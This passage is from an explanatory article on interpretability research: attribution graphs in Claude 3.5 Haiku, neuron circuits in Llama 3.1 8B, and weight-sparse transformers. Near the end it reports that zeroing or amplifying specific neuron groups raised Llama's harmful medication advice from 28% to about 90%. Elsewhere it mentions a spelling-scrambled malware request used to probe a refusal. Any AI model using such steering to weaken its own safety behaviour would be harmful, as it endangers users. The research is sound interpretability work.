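4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation constants fixed. Apart from the features' own thresholds, only additions and multiplications by constants remain.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.
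6. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting hypothesis by changing features in the original model.

After step 4, the effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a single product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$ along the residual stream and through the value and output matrices of attention heads. The effects on $t$ add up to its value before the threshold, much as the contributions of heads and neurons add up to a logit.

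A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so pruning is essential. The researchers take absolute values and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Suppose feature B supplies 0.75 of the input to a logit, and feature A supplies 0.6 of the input to B. Along this path, A has an influence of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 on the logit. Adding up the paths of every length gives

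$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ is now the table of rescaled connections. Keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output typically makes the graph ten times smaller.

Error nodes ensure the right output, but nobody can interpret them, and the mechanism shown in the graph may still be wrong. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling of the request. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

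Holding the attention patterns fixed means the graph doesn't show why a head reads from a particular place in the text, which earlier methods had explained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not the induction mechanism that makes a head read from there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features.

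### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to tasks ranging from naming the capital of the state containing Dallas to writing verse. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

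In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The rabbit features then fed into other features at the end of the second line that raised the logit of "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

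The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same rabbit features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. This effect on earlier words is the best reason to call this planning, because a model could represent a likely last word without using it until the end of the line.

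The researchers also tested whether the model plans the rhyme at the line break. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at each token in turn, while activating a feature for "green" taken from another poem. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

They then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the new line ended with the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had originally ended the next line with "peaceful night". The injections produced lines ending in "verdant green" and "a lone white rabbit", which make sense but no longer rhyme. In another poem the rabbit feature led to "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the animal's meaning as well as the word.

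These interventions show that the features can control the line, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute in normal use. *Circuit Tracing* reports that researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, or activate features that were not already active far more strongly than usual, to change the output. Also, with attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next has to agree with the graph, so the informative results are those further along the chain, especially the words the model writes.

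The graph also contained a late feature that activates just before "rabbit" and lowers that word's logit, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know why the features are so common.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

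The work is also slow. Anthropic reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on it, but they can look for the same behaviour in other models. *What’s the plan?* (2026) compared rhyme planning across language models and observed planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

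### When to start a new line

In October 2025, Anthropic researchers published a much more detailed account of another skill, predicting where a line of text ends. Many texts, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To predict the end of a line, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input gives none of these directly, because tokens arrive as numbers without their spelling.

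Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. In one of their main examples, the limit is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

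The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with patching and simple tests for quantities they expected the model to represent. They made little progress, partly because they did not yet distinguish the current count from the line width. They then used an attribution graph to identify the right quantities. They did most of the detailed analysis with features learned by a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder.

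Ten features track the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active at once. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 cover a circle of angles with overlapping ranges in much the same way.

### A count stored on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a single winding curve. The ten features lie close to this curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features approximately trace it.

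A linear fit alone would not have revealed the curve. It predicts the count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which could suggest that the model stores the count along one direction. But to keep 150 counts clearly apart on a line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still differ clearly from their neighbours.

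A curve can also be rotated, and the model uses this to notice that a line is nearly full. In a simplified version with a single circle, a count of $i$ characters sits at the angle $\omega i$ and a line width of $k$ at $\omega k$. The dot product of the two points is $\cos(\omega(i-k))$, which is largest when the line is already full. If an attention head's query and key matrices first turn the count by $\omega\varepsilon$, the score becomes

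$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-k)\big)$$

and is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the score peaks at 42 characters in a line of 50, and also at 72 in a line of 80, so one head works for any width. On a straight line, the score would be a multiple of $i \times k$ and would simply keep rising.

In Haiku, the token for the previous line break encodes the width of the line it ended. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they called boundary heads, that compare this width with the number of characters so far in the current line. The heads' query and key matrices align each character count with a slightly larger width, so the heads attend to the line break when the current line is near its end.

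### Several heads, one measurement

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain. Suppose $\omega$ is 6 degrees and a head's score peaks when 11 characters remain. Its score is 0.81 both when 5 remain and when 17 remain. A second head that peaks at 5 scores 1.00 for 5 and 0.31 for 17, so the two scores together distinguish these cases.

Haiku has sets of about three such heads, with different offsets. In the set described in most detail, one head's output changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20. Another's changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output moves along a nearly straight line, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, on which the possible numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. An explanation that labelled each head separately would leave out this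 measurement, which exists only in the sum.

The model also gets the current count by combining the outputs of several heads, here in the first layer. Each attends only to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count of tokens, which the head converts into characters at about four per token. A head that switches after 4 tokens and spreads its attention over 8 would contribute an estimate of about 16 characters early in the line and about 48 later. The head then corrects its estimate if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

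Other heads switch at different points. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The second layer's heads refine the first layer's estimate.

Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Some errors come from the model's prediction of the next word. The model seems to compare the remaining space with the length of one likely word, rather than give the line break the combined probability of all the words that are too long.

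### Changing the count and fooling it

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its directions from the residual stream in an early layer. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the count itself. At the end of the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different one:

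$$x \leftarrow x - \mu_{42} + \mu_{c}$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers for the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count 6 characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar swap also worked on the two-dimensional curve for the number of characters remaining.

The researchers then used the explanation to look for inputs that would mislead the model. At a line break, some of the heads that normally read from the previous line break also read from "@@", a marker in files that record changes to program code, where it makes sense to start counting after the marker. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads read from it too, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

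To check whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. With most pairs, a line break remained the most likely next token. The few that substantially disrupted this prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "||", and disruption tended to be greater when the pair diverted more of the counting heads' attention. The marker also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two texts was shorter. As with the printed words that fooled CLIP, the explanation helped researchers find errors that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

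Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. It is also unclear how widely models use such curves. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested four other quantities, including bracket depth and indentation, in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. It found curves covered by overlapping features when the model could get the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information across positions, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Haiku's character count also combines information across positions but still lies on such a curve, so this pattern does not hold for every model and task.

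### The price of learned features

The line-break study needed features to get started, but they split the single curve for the character count into ten parts. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding a model in such fragments a "complexity tax". People reading example texts could not tell many of the features apart until they tested them on artificially wrapped prose. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeated the experiment on open models, found that automatic labels also often miss what the features do in counting.

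Features also leave out part of the computation. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In an 18-layer research model, where the error was about 11.5%, the replacement model without error nodes gave the same most likely token as the original in only half of the cases tested, which excluded tokens that the original got wrong or that were easy to predict. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

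A larger transcoder reduces the reconstruction error but tends to split features into narrower ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore have to group features by hand, and the groups depend partly on their judgement. The features did better than the model's neurons on automated measures of readability, even when the researchers counted only strong neuron activations. *Circuit Tracing* still expects graphs of neurons to yield useful insights too.

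### Taking the weights apart instead

A transcoder learns to imitate the model with weights of its own. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose splitting up the original weights instead. Their method, developed at Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A helper network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes for as few important pieces as possible, while requiring that the output stay the same when the others are weakened or removed in any combination. These combinations include ones found by an algorithm that searches for those that change the output most.

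This requirement rules out false explanations that omit pieces whose effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 3 to some quantity and another subtracts 3. Removing both doesn't change the output, so an explanation that omits them would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unused pieces together. Removing only one does change the output, so under the stricter test both count as important.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, with an average of 205 used per token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when different pieces were kept and the remainder was left out. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had needed to predict text equally well.

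| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last figure looks poor, but there are few results to compare it with. Braun and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that left GPT-4 performing as if it had received 10% of its training, although it replaced the activations of just one layer. Removing some combinations of their own pieces also damages the output. A search for such combinations changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160.

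When each method was trained in its usual way, the pieces balanced accuracy and simplicity better than transcoders did. That lead disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective. The pieces did avoid the splitting problem, since allowing the method more of them did not increase the number it used.

They also cover attention, which attribution graphs originally held fixed. In the model's second attention layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, as in the induction circuit. Braun and colleagues traced this behaviour to one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, each spread across several heads. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Like the boundary heads in Haiku, these heads are easier to understand together than one by one.

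Because the pieces are part of the model's own weights, researchers can also edit them directly. Braun and colleagues edited them to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the effect they expected from their interpretation of the pieces.

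## Llama 3.1 8B: from Dallas to Texas to Austin, neuron by neuron

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps: identifying the state as Texas, then recalling that its capital is Austin. A language model that answers "Austin" straight away may have gone through both steps internally, or it may have memorised a link from Dallas and "capital" to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic traced the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. A second group then traced it in Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary neurons, partly to test whether the learned features were necessary.

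### The answer in learned features

In Haiku's attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group both led to features that raise the logit of "Austin". The researchers also found some "shortcut" reasoning alongside these steps.

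Suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. The researchers then asked the same question about Oakland and saved the California features. Substituting these for the Texas features on the Dallas prompt made Haiku answer "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

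Anyone can explore a graph of this prompt for the open model Gemma 2 2B on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. In a demonstration on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, suppressing the "capital" step changed the answer to "Texas".

### Neurons before and after the output projection

Researchers accepted the drawbacks and errors of learned features because neurons had done badly in comparisons. In one, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied how Pythia-70M matches a verb to its subject. About 100 learned features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

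Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons had used the wrong numbers as neurons. Each neuron $k$ adds its activation $n_k$ times its output vector to the residual stream, so entry $j$ of what the whole MLP layer adds is

$$m_j = \sum_k n_k\, w_{\text{out},k,j}$$

The earlier work built its circuits from the entries $m_j$. In Llama 3.1 8B, each entry mixes the outputs of 14,336 neurons, and each neuron's effect is spread over 4,096 entries. Suppose the stream had only four entries, and a neuron with activation 2 and output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) added (1, −1, 1, 1) to it. A circuit built from activations would need one unit to keep this effect, while a circuit built from entries would need all four, and each entry would also include contributions from other neurons.

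That alone doesn't guarantee that activations are better, since a concept could be spread over many neurons too. Arora and colleagues suggest that the non-linear function makes the difference. It acts on each neuron separately, which favours lining up useful quantities with single neurons during training. Nothing similar favours the individual entries of the output, because you could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would compute the same thing.

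They compared the two on four kinds of sentence:

| Start of the sentence | Right verb | Right verb if the subject's number changes |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score the units and 40 new pairs to test the circuit. They kept the highest-scoring units, mean-ablated the rest and measured the logit difference between the two verbs. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries that did equally well. Activations had more extreme scores, so a few of them covered more of the total effect. The high-scoring activations were spread through the model, while the high-scoring output entries were concentrated in the last two layers.

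### Scoring every neuron in one pass

Each neuron's score estimates how much it contributes. Measuring this by ablation would take a separate run for each of the hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradients take far less computation, because one backward pass through the model gives the effect of a tiny change in every activation at once. The score is the neuron's gradient multiplied by its activation.

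The estimate can be badly wrong when the effect of a tiny change is unlike the effect of a large one. Suppose the output is $\min(v, 1)$ and the neuron's activation $v$ is 2. Setting $v$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. But at $v = 2$ a tiny change in $v$ doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and the neuron gets a score of 0.

Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient over several points between a reference value $v'$ and the actual one:

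$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}} = (v - v')\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v' + \frac{i}{N}(v-v')}$$

With $v' = 0$ in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is about 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. However, Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes to compute this average, and it is only approximate.

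RelP (relevance patching) needs one backward pass. It treats each non-linear step as multiplication by a constant, the factor that step applied on this input. In the example, the step turned 2 into 1, so the factor is 0.5 and the score is again 1. Like the method behind Haiku's attribution graphs, RelP freezes the attention weights and the normalisation constants. In Llama, it also freezes the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in SiLU, so SiLU becomes $z$ times a constant.

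The frozen model gives the same output on this input as the original, and researchers use it only to compute gradients. They still test the resulting circuit on the original model.

One multiplication remains, between the two terms of a gated neuron. Neuron N in the invented Colosseum example had a gate term of 2 and an up term of 1.5. With SiLU's factor frozen at 0.88, its activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.64. Multiplying the gate term by its gradient gives 2 × (0.88 × 1.5) = 2.64, and the up term also gives 2.64. The total is 5.28, twice the neuron's activation. RelP corrects this with the half rule, which halves the gradient at every such product. Without the rule, passing through ten MLP layers would make a path's contribution 1,024 times too large.

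With these changes, the score of a neuron is

$$\text{score}_{\text{RelP}} = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

When there is no second sentence to compare with, $v'$ is zero and the score is simply activation times gradient.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave something to whom. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, RelP's correlation with patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. On a benchmark of circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as the best method based on ordinary gradients.

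### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

For single neurons, the choice of score did matter. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features from sparse autoencoders, but the gap closed with RelP. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. Circuits of neurons were also small when the researchers scored neurons without the second sentence of each pair. This matters because ordinary text doesn't come in such pairs.

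Some of these neurons have roles that fit the task. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17 (L17/N4140), activates on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in late layers. For instance, L29/N10537 activates before forms of "be", also in several languages.

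Attention heads must carry the subject's number from the first position to the second. The test ablated only neurons, so the heads kept working. The scores therefore show that 200 neurons are enough for the MLP layers' part of the task, but not how the number reaches the verb.

The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, removed the weakest connections between them, and found that they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%. A wiring diagram of that size is too large for a person to read, whereas a list of 200 neurons can be read in an afternoon.

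### Twenty-three neurons for Dallas

The researchers studied the Dallas question in the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, and wrote 50 questions of the same form about different cities. They scored each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that supplied at least 0.5% of that sum. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

An earlier project had produced descriptions of the model's neurons. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and the project kept the one from which a second model could best predict the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues read the descriptions for the 257 neurons and picked 23 neurons that seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups that match the ones in Haiku. The plus or minus after a neuron's number shows whether its activation is positive or negative,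 because a gated neuron can mean different things in each case.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Example and what it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | L19/N2520−, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | L19/N4478+, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | L0/N12136−, mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | L21/N3093+ |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 17 to 23 | L23/N8079−, "is" in statements about state capitals |
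| "Say Austin" | 3 | 30 and 31 | L30/N8371+, words ending in "un" |

Although this is a different model, analysed in a different way, it also has neurons for the same steps. But some of the group names are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas.

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations of each by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the answer. Perhaps "Dallas" and "capital" are enough for the model to answer, or perhaps this group's six neurons carry only a small part of the information. The researchers chose the factor separately for each group, so the sizes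 of the effects are hard to compare.

The most convincing result comes from a single neuron, L23/N8079−, which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. The researchers scaled it from 0 to 2 times its normal activation on all 50 questions. In most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The changes are modest, and the effect holds well beyond the example in which the researchers found it. This shows that the model has the state available and that one neuron can determine which of the two names it gives. The California swap in Haiku is more direct evidence on whether a model uses the state to look up the capital.

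The researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand, which limits what one can conclude from the graph. They chose them for their descriptions, knowing which groups had turned up in Haiku. The 23 are less than a tenth of the neurons traced, and the six-group explanation leaves out the other 234 that passed the threshold. The researchers tested the Dallas circuit by steering it, which doesn't show how much of the answer the 23 neurons would produce alone.

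They had also excluded 12 neurons before tracing, because these appeared in every circuit and at many positions. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to find what is particular to a question about capitals, though they may still be necessary for answering it.

Choosing neurons by their descriptions can also miss important ones. In the same model, L21/N10677− contributes almost only to sums that end in 1, and its contribution separates those sums from others nearly perfectly. Its description mentions the word "and" before lists, so someone searching the descriptions for arithmetic neurons would probably have passed over it.

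### Where attention heads come in

Like Haiku's attribution graphs, these graphs of neurons don't show why an attention head reads from the positions it does. The heads also aren't units in the graph, so if a head reads a vector that contains "Texas" and writes one that contains "Austin", the graph shows only a connection between two neurons.

Earlier research on factual recall suggests that attention heads do much of this work. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, the study used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly, and it found three stages of recall.

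First, early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. The researchers converted this vector into a list of its 50 most likely tokens and measured what share of them appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In later layers, the share came close to 50%. Switching off a run of early MLP layers cut it by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

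Information about the relation, here "is owned by", then moves to the last token, and information about the subject follows in higher layers. The researchers established this order by blocking the last token from reading certain positions in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

Finally, attention heads extract the answer. In 68.2% of the sentences for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added a vector at the last token that pointed most strongly to the word the model then predicted, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than pass on a word that was already prominent. In 30.2% of these extractions, a head's value and output matrices contained the link from subject to answer. At least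 some facts therefore seem to be stored in heads, although researchers had mostly looked for them in MLP layers.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that converting vectors into tokens is only approximate, especially in early layers. They also cite a finding that editing weights far from where other methods located a fact can change that fact, so the place where a fact appears may not be the only place that matters.

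The first part of the Dallas circuit fits this account well. The two "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5 and one of the "Texas" neurons is in layer 6, which is where one would expect early MLP layers to add "Texas" to the model's representation of Dallas. The step to Austin is less clear. An attention head could extract "Austin" from the enriched vector, with the neurons in layers 30 and 31 only strengthening it, or those late neurons could supply the name themselves. A graph of neurons with frozen attention can't distinguish between these possibilities. One way to find out would be to ablate individual heads between layers 6 and 30 and measure the effect on the "say Austin" neurons.

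### Automating the descriptions

Choosing and grouping neurons by hand is also too slow to repeat for many questions. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both steps. Its program first traces the neurons with RelP, then records how much each word of the question contributed to each neuron's activation and how much that neuron contributed to the logit of each likely answer. The researchers found that, beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens are not enough to explain a neuron's activation, yet the usual lists of texts that activate a neuron put most weight on nearby words.

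ADAG groups neurons that are similar in both respects. If $a$ is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and $b$ that of their effects, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

averaged over the questions. Two neurons with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$ get 0.45. If their effects are opposed, $b$ becomes 0 and so does $s$, however similar their inputs are. This keeps neurons that raise an answer apart from those that lower it, which would otherwise cancel when someone steers the group.

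Language models then write descriptions of each group, which are scored by how well a model can predict the recorded contributions from the description alone. On eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the correlation between predicted and real input contributions averaged 0.774 for the automatic descriptions and 0.779 for a human expert's. For effects on the answer, it averaged 0.812 for the automatic descriptions and 0.648 for the expert's. The comparison is biased towards the automatic descriptions, because ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts by the same score. For effects on the answer, the same language model also wrote and scored the descriptions.

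Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on all the questions about capitals and had it form 64 groups. They then set each group's activations to zero. The table shows the results for three questions, using ADAG's labels for the groups.

| Group set to zero | Right answer: Austin | Right answer: Sacramento | Right answer: Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
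| "State name bias" | Austin 94.1% | Sacramento 74.2% | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |
| City and state in question | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% | Sacramento 89.1% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |

Without any change, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the first group makes the model answer with the state on all three questions. The second group helps explain a mistake. Removing most groups on the third question leaves "Georgia" at around 63% and "Atlanta" at around 33%, so the model seems to get this question wrong even without any change. Removing "state name bias" makes "Atlanta" the most likely answer.

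In the last row, removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowers the probability of "Austin" considerably, but removing "Los Angeles California" hardly affects that of "Sacramento". These groups also combine the city with its state, so ADAG does not separate the first step of the reasoning, from Dallas to Texas. This may be because of how ADAG compares neurons. If a Dallas neuron activates a Texas neuron, both are active because of the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so ADAG treats them as similar even though one comes before the other.

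ADAG is fast enough for much larger sets of prompts. The researchers traced 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs, and also ran it on Qwen3 32B, a model about four times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. They then used it on a prompt whose circuit nobody had mapped, which sometimes gets Llama to tell a user to take five leftover pills at once. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of replies. Setting the activations of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88%, though the share of incoherent replies rose from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 90%.

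ADAG gave another group a misleading label, "medication safety deflection". The label suggests that removing the group would make harmful advice more common, but when the researchers removed it, none of the 50 replies contained harmful advice.

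## Language models trained with few connections so that their circuits can be read

The circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B had few neurons but far too many connections for a person to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training models with few connections. Their models are small transformers that predict Python code.

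### Forcing most weights to zero

Each training step first updates all the weights as usual. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two entries out of four, the row (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −1.2) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). A weight set to zero can return, because the next update still applies to it and may make it one of the largest again.

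Training starts with all the weights in use, and the number in use falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as a few dozen connections per neuron instead of thousands. In most places, the models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations. A table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone stays dense, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

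A neuron with so few connections can read from only a few entries of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many entries or many neurons would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training should favour one concept per unit.

### Cutting out a circuit

The nodes in these circuits are smaller than those in the circuits of GPT-2 small, where a whole attention head counted as one node. Here, a node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector (an attention channel), or one entry of the residual stream (a residual channel) at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

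Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch. Switching a node off mean-ablates it, with the average taken over the training data. A second round of training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times (\text{number of nodes switched on})$$

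A switch jumps from off to on, so it has no useful gradient. The researchers used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They then rescaled the logits and took the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

### Closing a string

Python programmers can put a string in single or double quotes, but the closing quote must match the opening one. The model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

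1. The embedding of the token `("` writes to one residual channel, and the embedding of `('` writes to another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. The "quote detector" (channel 985) is positive for both tokens. The "quote type classifier" (channel 460) is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
3. In layer 10, head 82 uses the detector as its key (channel 1) and the classifier as its value (channel 0). The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head reads from the opening quote wherever it is.
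4. The head writes the result to residual channel 83. A positive value there favours the token `")` and a negative value favours `')`.

The table follows head 82 through the text `say("hi there`, with invented numbers and a query of 2.

| Token | `say` | `("` | `hi` | `there` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, from the quote detector | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (query × key) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
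| Value, from the type classifier | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The head outputs 0.99 × 2, or about +2. If the string had opened with a single quote, the value would be −2 and the output about −2, and nothing else in the table would change.

This explains what the head copies and also where it reads, the second of which the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku originally left out. Some of the explanation also holds outside the task. Across the whole training distribution, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues picked this node as an unusually clean example. Fixing the query at a constant on all training text raised the loss about 18% as much as removing it did, so "constant" is a good but imperfect description. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The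 circuit uses 9 of them, and a person could check the other 32 by hand.

### Counting brackets

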